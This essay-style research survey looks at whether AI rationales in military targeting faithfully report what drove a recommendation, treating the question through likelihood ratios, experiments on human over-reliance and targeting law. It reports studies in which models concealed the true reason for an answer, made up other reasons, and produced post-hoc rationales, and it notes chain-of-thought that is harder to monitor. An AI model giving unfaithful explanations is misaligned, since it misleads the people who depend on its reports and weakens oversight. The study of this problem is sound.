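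When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually did not give the inserted reason. The three models disclosed it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of replies when it was absurd (hatred of humans), and in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% when it was respectable. The models often made up a different reason, such as a focus on diversity of fields. The researchers seem to have asked the question after all 30,000 insertions, including those that failed to remove the item, which would lower the disclosure rates. Even so, disclosure of the respectable reason ranged from 14% to 71% on the same task, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

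Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests overstate how often rationales are unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out the hint may show only that the account is incomplete. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, with at least 80% of the reasoning texts failing the hint test. They then applied other tests to the failures, such as replacing the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the failures counted as faithful on another test. Repeated sampling also raised the chance that a model would mention the hint at least once. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was nearly 90% for one model over 16 attempts.

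This criticism is strongest where the stated reasons also mattered. In the warehouse example they did not, so the rationale is both incomplete and wrong about the cause. A commander would also normally read one rationale, not sixteen. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in metadata attached to the question, and such metadata is more like an old database entry than a professor's opinion is.

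### Answers settled before the reasoning

Other researchers check whether the model already has an answer before it writes its reasoning. They record its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and build a simple classifier, called a probe, that predicts the final answer from these numbers.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict the final answers of five small models from their activations just before the reasoning began. On three yes-or-no tasks, including judging whether a statement about sport was plausible, the probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped the models most, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.88. When the researchers shifted the activations in the direction the probe had found, the answer often flipped and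 the model generated reasons for the new one, including, in one case, the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly require recall, a probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science problems, the probe and the reader gained accuracy at more similar rates. The mismatch, measured so that zero means equal rates, was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science problems for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. Some of the text did reflect changes inside the model, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected large internal shifts.

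A rationale may still be faithful when the model reaches its answer early. An experienced analyst may recognise a rocket store at a glance and then correctly write down the features by which they recognised it. The probes suggest that the written steps did not produce the answer, but the reasons in them may still be the right ones. The pattern is still worrying for targeting, because matching a building to an old list resembles recall more than deduction.

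### Evidence that explanations are informative

If a rationale reports what drove a decision, it should help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) uses this idea to build a test without planted hints. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then select a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two recorded features. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will judge the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

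The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. A perfect score was impossible because models do not always answer consistently. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored about 36% against a ceiling of about 78%. The overall finding also held for chains of thought. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related experiment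 with human readers as well as model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

This is good evidence that rationales are informative. It comes from ordinary cases, and the method will still work on newer models that planted hints no longer mislead. The main results also concern explanations written for users, the kind a commander would probably see, whereas many hint studies examine the reasoning before the answer.

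Most of the benefit, however, does not depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, they fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other model's explanation was therefore almost as informative as the model's own. In the warehouse example, a second model given the file and the recommendation might cite the lorries too.

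About 7% of the frontier models' explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong, compared with 13% to 15% for the two smallest models. GPT-5.2 gave one such explanation for a dilemma in which a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. The model chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

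The average score was 6% on moral dilemmas like this one and 43% on diabetes diagnosis, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no benefit. Deciding whether a building holds rockets is more like a diagnosis, while deciding whether the expected civilian harm is excessive is closer to the dilemmas.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for the causes of odd model behaviour in real user conversations. An investigating model edited the prompt and checked across 30 responses whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 once the parameters had neutral names. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

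The same researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's activations could help a predictor guess which edits would matter. None of them helped, so inspecting a model's internals cannot yet reliably replace rerunning it. Training models on the results of these experiments made them better at predicting their own behaviour, but training them to write explanations had mixed results.

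### What the rates mean for a commander

None of these experiments involved targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, a 2025 study of simulated conflicts, found that every model tested selected civilian targets, but it did not measure whether the models' stated reasons were faithful. Shoker and Dorsey point out that when developers test whether a model is safe to sell, they leave out military decision support. They add that a model that performs acceptably on a fixed test may behave very differently in a workflow where people have seconds to judge each output.

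*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that no single test catches every kind of failure. The newest models may also be harder to check. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models.

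These studies show that unfaithful explanations occur in many kinds of models, and that the risk is probably higher when the decisive material comes from a database. They do not give the probability that a particular rationale is unfaithful. The 25% and 39% figures from 2025 apply only to cases where a hint had already changed the answer. To turn such a figure into a rate for all recommendations, a commander would also need to know how often something unstated could be driving them.

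Suppose that old target-list entries determine one recommendation in ten, and that the rationale mentions the entry in a quarter of those cases. Then 7.5% of all rationales omit the real cause. If old entries determine half of the recommendations, the figure rises to 37.5%. The 7% figure for highly misleading explanations doesn't show how often old entries determine a recommendation, because it counts failed predictions about neighbouring cases. Mayne and colleagues also caution that their average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. A force could estimate how often old entries determine its own tool's recommendations by rerunning closed target files without those entries and counting how many recommendations change.

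## What an unfaithful rationale is worth as evidence about the target

Even if a force knew how often its tool's rationales were unfaithful, the commander would still have to decide what to believe about this warehouse. An unfaithful rationale can contain true statements and accompany a correct recommendation.

### Whether a rationale adds information

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a result that looks bad for rationales. They measure an explanation's value by how far it could improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner, who draws every correct inference from the available material. If a system builds its explanation from the model's input and its prediction, a reasoner who already has both gains nothing from the explanation:

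*R*(input, prediction, explanation) = *R*(input, prediction)

Here *R* is the best average result anyone could achieve with the items in brackets. Even the prediction cannot improve that result for a reasoner who has all of the model's input.

Unlike an ideal reasoner, a commander has not read the whole file, and he could not weigh thousands of detections and intercepts if he had. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations can help people like him make better use of the facts, though they cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement. A language model may also add general knowledge from its training, for example that a certain type of lorry often carries rockets, but that is another factual claim, which an officer can look up.

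The model has no access to the warehouse beyond the material in its input, so its reasons are not a new observation of the warehouse. A rationale can therefore be informative to a commander by passing on facts from that input.

### The recommendation, the cited facts and the causal claim

If an AI tells a commander that he should strike a warehouse because of night traffic and an intercepted message, it has given him a recommendation, two facts, and a claim that those facts led to the recommendation. Each needs a different kind of assessment.

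The value of the recommendation as evidence depends on the system's tested record in similar conditions. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024), a work on forensic evidence, describes how a decision-maker can treat an expert's opinion as new data and use performance records to set its likelihood ratio. In targeting, that ratio is the probability of the evidence if the target is lawful divided by its probability if the target is not. If a tool recommends 80% of real rocket stores and 20% of ordinary warehouses, its recommendation has a ratio of 4. The calculation does not use the rationale, so an unfaithful one does not reduce the ratio. This does not settle whether the law lets a commander do without reasons when the record is good.

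The staff can check the cited facts, and each fact has its own likelihood ratio, whatever the model did with it.

The rationale's causal claim is about the model, not the target. The explanations Mayne and colleagues tested gave information about a model's criteria, but not about whether a patient had heart disease. The claim still bears indirectly on the target, because it affects which part of the test record applies. The ratio of 4 might be an average over recommendations based on fresh imagery and others based on old target-list entries. If the ratio for the old entries is only 1.5, then 1.5 is the right figure for this warehouse, but a reader could not tell that from the unfaithful rationale.

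### The warehouse in odds

The following numbers are invented. The odds that the warehouse holds rockets are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, provided the ratio accounts for the evidence already counted.

Suppose that the staff start at 60%, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The recommendation has a ratio of 4:

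1.5 × 4 = 6, or a probability of 6/7 = 86%

The commander then reads the rationale, finds it convincing, and counts it as separate evidence with a ratio of 3:

6 × 3 = 18, or a probability of 18/19 = 95%

The estimated chance of bombing a civilian building has fallen from one in seven to about one in nineteen. That drop is justified only if, among the buildings the tool recommends, convincing rationales are three times as common for real rocket stores as for ordinary warehouses. If the model writes equally convincing rationales for its mistakes, the ratio is 1 and the probability that the building is a rocket store stays at 86%. Whether 86% is enough depends on how sure a commander must be, which lawyers dispute.

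Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* makes the same point with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the other owner to hire a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that box B has the diamond and then fills the space above with signs in its favour. The conclusion is evidence only of what led the arguer to write it, which was the higher bid, and the reasons added afterwards cannot change that. A curious inquirer who lists the signs for both boxes before reaching a conclusion may produce a similar page, but the inquirer's conclusion depends on the signs.

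The warehouse model's recommendation is better evidence than the hired arguer's. It rests on an old target-list entry, which has some connection with what is in the building, so it still provides some evidence about the target.

### How good the reasons for wrong answers are

One objection is that a convincing rationale should be some evidence about the target even if it is unfaithful, because false conclusions are usually harder to defend than true ones. Experiments would be needed to measure how strong that evidence is.

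Models can produce reasons on demand. For *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), researchers told models to write a short rationale for a given answer "no matter what", and another against it. The rationales changed how plausible people found the answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers difficult science and maths problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, which is roughly the position of a commander without time to open the file. Those who saw a one-sided argument for the answer accepted 75% of the right answers and, by calculation from the published figures, about 58% of the wrong ones. Their acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The ratio was about 1.1 among participants who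 saw only the answer, and highest, at about 1.4, among those who saw arguments both for and against it. With 25 people in each group, the differences are uncertain, but none of these ratios is close to 3. A ratio of 1.3 would raise the probability in the warehouse example from 86% to 89%.

A force might ask another model to check the target instead. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. Without explanations, the judges accepted an average of 77% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. With a plain justification, they accepted 87% and 70%. Their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change, so the explanations mostly made them accept more answers of both kinds. Judges that had first called a wrong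 answer "definitely incorrect" still accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation.

Two judges did not follow the pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to the explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it had them, although it was misled on a separate set of images.

Other experiments are more favourable to rationales. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When they saw a model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. When they saw the prediction alone, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. The explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test the argument, whereas someone reading a warehouse rationale cannot check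 from the text what is in the lorries.

The wording of a rationale may also hint that the model's answer is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) used simple statistical classifiers to identify which words in a text counted for or against the label a model had chosen. Across more than 100,000 film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries, the model's explanations for wrong labels contained more of the words that counted against the chosen label than its explanations for correct ones did. A force with a large set of solved cases could perhaps build a warning system from this pattern, but a commander reading a single rationale has no such list of words to check it against.

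The ratio is probably a little above 1 for a reader who cannot test the argument. Justifying a ratio of 3 would require evidence from the force's own tool, and nobody has published any for targeting.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that the lorries are real, and that night traffic is 1.5 times as common at rocket stores as at ordinary warehouses. The old entry produced the recommendation, so the traffic has not yet affected the odds, and the commander can add it:

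6 × 1.5 = 9, or a probability of 90%

If the rationale had been faithful, and the lorries had produced the recommendation, the ratio of 4 would already include them. Multiplying by a further 1.5 would count them twice, so the figure should stay at 86%. A true fact can therefore add more evidence when the model did not use it.

Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, call the mistake the double-counting fallacy. In their example, a fingerprint analyst finds a weak match between a suspect and a murder weapon, then hears that the DNA does not match and changes the report to "no match". The court now has two results in the suspect's favour, both based on the DNA test, and the suspect, who is guilty, goes free.

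The old target-list entry creates the same danger. The model's advice came from that entry, so finding the warehouse recorded there as a rocket store does not confirm the advice, though a careful officer might think it does. The staff may also have chosen the starting figure of 60% because the warehouse was on the list. If so, the recommendation adds no evidence and the probability is still 60%, but a commander who counted the recommendation and a persuasive rationale as new evidence would put it at 95%.

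With a faithful rationale, the commander would have known that the pieces of evidence overlapped. Gebharter and Sikorski compare a decision-maker who knows how the pieces of evidence are causally connected with one who treats them as independent. A commander who relies on an unfaithful rationale treats them as independent without realizing it.

Forensic scientists try to prevent the overlap by limiting what each analyst sees. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, recommended in *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* that a fingerprint examiner should not take account of a suspect's confession, even though a confession makes a match more likely. The police and the jury will weigh the confession themselves. However, an examiner who knows the other evidence may be right more often. A targeting tool involves the same trade-off. Giving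 it the whole file may improve its recommendations, but the staff can then no longer safely treat anything else in the file as separate evidence.

### Choosing which facts to cite

The 90% figure also assumes that the commander would have heard about the lorries whatever they showed. But a model writing a rationale can choose what to cite from everything in a large file.

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, shows why the choice matters. A coin is biased two to one, with an equal chance that it favours heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The right conclusion depends on how that person decided what to report:

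| How the speaker chose the flips | Likelihood ratio for a heads bias | Probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Named these three flips before making them | 8 | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random, however many there were | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head, so the other seven flips were tails | 1/16 | 6% |

For the warehouse, suppose that a model searches twenty indicators, such as night traffic, a new fence or a guard at the gate. Each one fits 40% of ordinary warehouses and 60% of rocket stores, which is where a ratio of 1.5 comes from. If the indicators are independent, the chance that at least one fits an ordinary warehouse is

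1 − 0.6²⁰ = 99.996%

The chance that at least two indicators fit, enough for a rationale like the one in the example, is 99.95%. At least two would almost certainly fit a rocket store too. The ratio is therefore almost 1, and the probability goes back to 86%, even though every cited fact is true. In reality some indicators occur together, which makes a chance fit a little less certain, but a long enough file will nearly always contain something suspicious.

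The full list of results would be informative because it includes the indicators that did not fit, which matter as much as those that did. A rationale that cites only two fits leaves them out. On the same assumptions, and if none of the indicators influenced the recommendation, twelve fits out of twenty give a likelihood ratio of about 5 in favour of a rocket store, and eight out of twenty give a ratio of about 5 against.

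Economists have studied this problem in senders who want to persuade. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) observes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete, and shows that senders with large datasets can gain by dropping unfavourable observations. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender can run extra tests in private and reveal only the helpful ones. If the receiver knows the maximum number of tests, the sender can prove that nothing is missing by running and disclosing all of them. The sender's credibility can suffer when the receiver does not know this maximum. The same arithmetic applies to a language model with no intent to persuade, because it depends on how facts are selected, not why. Requiring the tool to report on a fixed list of indicators every time would remove much of the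 uncertainty about what it left out.

Some cited facts are strong evidence even if the model selected them to support its conclusion. If the footage showed soldiers unloading rockets, the commander should treat it as strong evidence of military use, however the model came to mention it, because almost no ordinary warehouse would appear in such footage. Night traffic is weak evidence because many ordinary warehouses have it.

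### What a test record is worth in a new theatre

Because the rationale is worth so little as evidence, most of the rise from 60% to 86% comes from the recommendation's ratio of 4, which is based on tests elsewhere. Suppose that in the new theatre traders move goods at night to avoid air raids and the enemy has emptied many of its old stores. The tool still recommends 80% of real rocket stores, but it now also recommends half of the ordinary warehouses. Its ratio falls to 1.6, and the commander's confidence should be 71% rather than 86%.

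AI researchers have seen similar drops. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that trains models to report what influenced them. It gained 35 percentage points in a test with planted hints, but only 2 on a broader set of questions. Maven's early tank detector also did much worse in snow.

A success rate measured in one setting applies to another even less reliably than a likelihood ratio does. A tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 is right in 80% of its recommendations in a trial where half of the warehouses hold rockets, but in only 17% in a city where one in twenty does.

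Small trials add more doubt. If a tool wrongly recommended two of ten civilian warehouses, the usual 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If it also recommended 80% of real stores, the ratio of that rate to the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to more than 30.

The commander's staff would also need to know how the testers decided which warehouses really held rockets. If the testers relied on the existing target list, a model that copied old entries would have scored very well.

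## Whether being persuaded was reasonable

Suppose the commander approves the strike, the warehouse turns out to have held flour, and an investigator asks why he believed the recommendation. He answers that the rationale would have convinced any competent officer. His defence relies on a factual claim about how officers respond to machine-written reasons and a legal claim that a commander acts reasonably if most of his peers would have made the same mistake. Researchers have tested parts of the factual claim, but the legal claim depends on what "reasonable" means.

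### How readers respond to explanations

According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), over-reliance on AI usually means accepting its incorrect output, or leaving a decision to it when that is inappropriate. The US Army's research laboratory helped run one of the larger experiments on whether written reasons increase over-reliance, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 320 people online to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the facts of the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only these, while others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive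 explanation.

The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the prediction was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising as the explanations became more persuasive, but it tapered off with the most forceful ones, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Only the neutral text clearly raised reliance, and a targeting tool would probably generate such text. The participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right. A commander seldom gets feedback so quickly, and may take much longer to notice that a tool's bad advice reads as well as its good advice.

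Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation in words or as a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The sample was small, and explanations did help in the same researchers' experiment with law school questions.

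In the Arizona State University experiment, Palod and colleagues asked school leavers to judge AI answers to hard science and maths problems. The experiment compared five displays, with 25 people assigned to each. Participants also rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
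|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54% | (none shown) |
| Full reasoning trace | 54% | 57% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 47% | 72% |

Nearly the same acceptance rates follow from the paper's figures for precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Because half of the answers were wrong,

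wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

This gives about 53% for the answer alone (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533), 58% for the one-sided argument, and 47% for the two-sided one.

Each rate comes from only about 100 judgements. The four-point gap between the one-sided argument and the answer alone has a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +18 percentage points, so the argument may have made no difference. The 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could also be due to chance, with an interval of about −3 to +25. Because each person made four of the judgements, the true uncertainty is probably greater.

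Even at face value, these rates do not help the commander much. Participants accepted 54% of the wrong answers with no explanation, so a commander who blames the rationale might well have followed the recommendation without it. Participants who read an argument for a wrong answer still rejected that answer 42% of the time.

The helpfulness ratings also support the commander. Participants rated the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, and the answering model's own reasoning the least helpful, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards, independently of that reasoning. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw responses one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A commander's feeling that he understands the recommendation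 is therefore very weak evidence that the rationale is faithful.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations written to mislead. They gave 205 people 40 questions each, 30 of them with a wrong answer and an explanation meant to make it credible. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating. When that reason was the explanation, as it was about 65% of the time, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The ratings measure stated trust, not decisions, and people probably relied on their own knowledge mainly when they had some. The warehouse model's rationale is not meant to mislead, but a commander who knows nothing else about the building has only that rationale to judge by. An officer who knows the district could compare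 it with what he knows.

Working habits seem to matter too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 77 people did quizzes, summaries and trip planning with a language model seeded with plausible misinformation. Participants who over-relied less had read the task carefully, while those who over-relied more tended to skip that step, copy whole paragraphs and accept misinformation even after hesitating. If careful habits protect some readers, the commander cannot assume that every competent officer would have believed the rationale.

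### How soldiers respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* distinguishes it from complacency, in which excessive trust makes people less vigilant. An officer who believes an AI's rationale despite a contrary report shows automation bias, while one who never looks for other reports is complacent.

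Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets did the experiment in May 2025, and the comparison group had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

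In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and AI background, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

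The result is encouraging, but the advice came without reasons, so the experiment does not show whether cadets can resist a persuasive rationale. The three-year gap also matters, because cadets in 2025 had probably seen far more AI mistakes than the public had in 2022. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

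An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found even less deference to AI. Officer trainees watched short video clips and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had AI labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees who watched clear footage, or of another 27 who watched a darker, blurred version. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first visible mistake.

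The group of 27 was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The trainees could also look for the gun or camera themselves, whereas the warehouse commander cannot see inside the building. He would also have no visible mistake to alert him, because both cited facts are correct.

Professional experience does not always protect people from following bad automated advice. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Army research psychologist Michael Hay describes NASA flight-deck experiments on this problem. Crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often than crews using paper checklists, and talked less among themselves before deciding. A headquarters could lose the same kind of discussion if everyone has read the same convincing AI rationale.

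None of these experiments tested experienced commanders on real targeting files with rationales that researchers had measured as unfaithful. Fatigue and danger might make commanders rely on a tool more than students do, while a staff of analysts and lawyers might make them rely on it less. Hay wants the Army to run its own tests under combat-like stress because he doubts that civilian findings will carry over automatically. Until someone runs such tests, the commander can fairly say that many people miss bad advice when it comes with plausible reasons, but he has no good evidence that a competent officer would have missed it here.

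### The typical officer and the careful officer

Lawyers could read "reasonable" to mean what most competent officers would do in the commander's place. This reading has some appeal, because the law of attack has to guide people, and a standard that nearly all of them would fail gives them little guidance. The commander would not have discovered that the rationale was unfaithful by reading it more closely, and blaming him for believing it may also seem like hindsight.

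On the other reading, the reasonable commander is a careful officer who does what he should with the information and time he has. Article 57 and the Galić test fit this reading better, because a tribunal applying either one could find a common practice careless.

The descriptive reading also needs a comparison group, and the choice of group can decide the case. By the adjusted West Point estimates, cadets follow wrong advice about one time in twelve and members of the public nearly one time in five, so the commander's mistake would be unusual in either group. In the Arizona State experiment, however, readers of a one-sided argument accepted most of the wrong answers. If a tribunal compared the commander with officers in his own force, poor training across the force could strengthen his defence.

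Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection similarly "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgement. Career incentives could have the same effect. Hay points out in his Modern War Institute article that a commander who trusts his own expertise and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can argue that he used the most advanced tool available. If most officers follow the tool to protect their careers, the descriptive reading would make that practice the legal standard.

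What other officers would have done is still useful evidence. If nearly all of a group of careful officers believed the rationale, given the same file and the same amount of time, that would suggest feasible care would not have prevented the mistake. Their agreement would suggest much less if they had all approved the strike after a glance at the screen.

### A known weakness

Under the careful-officer reading, a commander does nothing wrong by finding an AI's rationale convincing, but he may be at fault if he had time to guard against a known weakness and did not. Similarly, even experienced pilots can lose their sense of which way is up in cloud. Pilots aren't to blame for the illusion, but because it is well known, competent ones rely on their instruments.

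Armed forces have been warned about this weakness. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls automation bias a significant challenge in military operations and urges decision-makers to prepare for it. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not a treaty, and it does not show what a particular commander learned in training, but a government that endorsed it would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

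A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A commander whose tool has an excellent record may therefore be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

A defender of the commander can object that nobody has shown which safeguards work. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the usual remedies into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Two-sided explanations are of the first kind. In the Arizona State experiment, readers who had them accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the difference may be due to chance. Among participants who said they already knew the answer, those with two-sided explanations judged the AI correctly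 62% of the time, compared with 80% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Those groups were tiny, but an invented counterargument may make people who were right doubt themselves.

Two accounts of a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues differ on how well other remedies worked. Palod and colleagues say the interventions reduced over-reliance without making people better at relying on AI when they should. Marusich and colleagues are more favourable, reporting that persistent disclaimers tended to help while other measures could slow decisions.

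A safeguard that taught officers to ignore their tools could also kill civilians. In the West Point experiment, cadets and members of the public alike rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

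These objections count against making any particular safeguard compulsory, but they are a weaker reason for having none, since some safeguards take very little effort. The warehouse tool could also list the points against its own recommendation, such as an innocent explanation for the night traffic. That would probably have lowered the commander's confidence, which was too high. But a model that omits the old target-list entry from its reasons for a strike may also omit it from its reasons against one, so a two-sided rationale can be just as unfaithful.

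Another simple safeguard might have exposed the problem. Before opening the recommendation, an analyst could write down how strongly the lorry footage and the intercept suggest a rocket store. An honest analyst would probably have called them inconclusive. When the model then confidently recommended the strike, citing only those two items, the staff would have had a reason to ask about the mismatch and check what else was in the file. Participants in the West Point and visual-puzzle experiments also answered before they saw any advice. In the puzzle study, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. That shows only that people who are confident in their own view are harder to persuade, and their view may be wrong.

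An individual commander may have no say in the conditions under which he relies on an AI's rationale. An article in the online magazine War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the criteria for evaluating officers determine whether officers exercise judgement or treat it as a hindrance. Kahn and colleagues similarly observe that if standing procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions and not with the operator's bias. A commander who had four minutes, a screen that someone else designed and an order to keep pace might be excused for believing the rationale. The officials who chose the screen and set the pace cannot use the same excuse, because they had months to consider how people would respond to it.

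In the warehouse case, the defence depends mostly on time. If the staff believed that a rocket launch was minutes away and the cited facts had checked out, a careful officer might well have been persuaded too. If they had a day, the commander would need to explain why nobody assessed the lorries and the message before reading the model's interpretation of them. He could not excuse the omission by showing that his colleagues would have skipped that step too.

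## How the law treats commanders who rely on other people's reports

The warehouse commander has another defence. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not verify in person. Other people fly over the building, intercept the messages and write the summaries. If the law lets him rely on an analyst who turns out to be wrong, he can argue that it should also let him rely on a model.

### The Red Cross commentary

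Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues set out the usual view in *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, written for the ICRC and published in 1987. They accept that people who plan or decide on an attack rely on information given to them and cannot be expected to have personal knowledge of the target, but still hold those people responsible. Anyone making such a decision who has even slight doubt must seek more information and, where necessary, send out another reconnaissance mission. Their evaluation of the information "must include a serious check of its accuracy".

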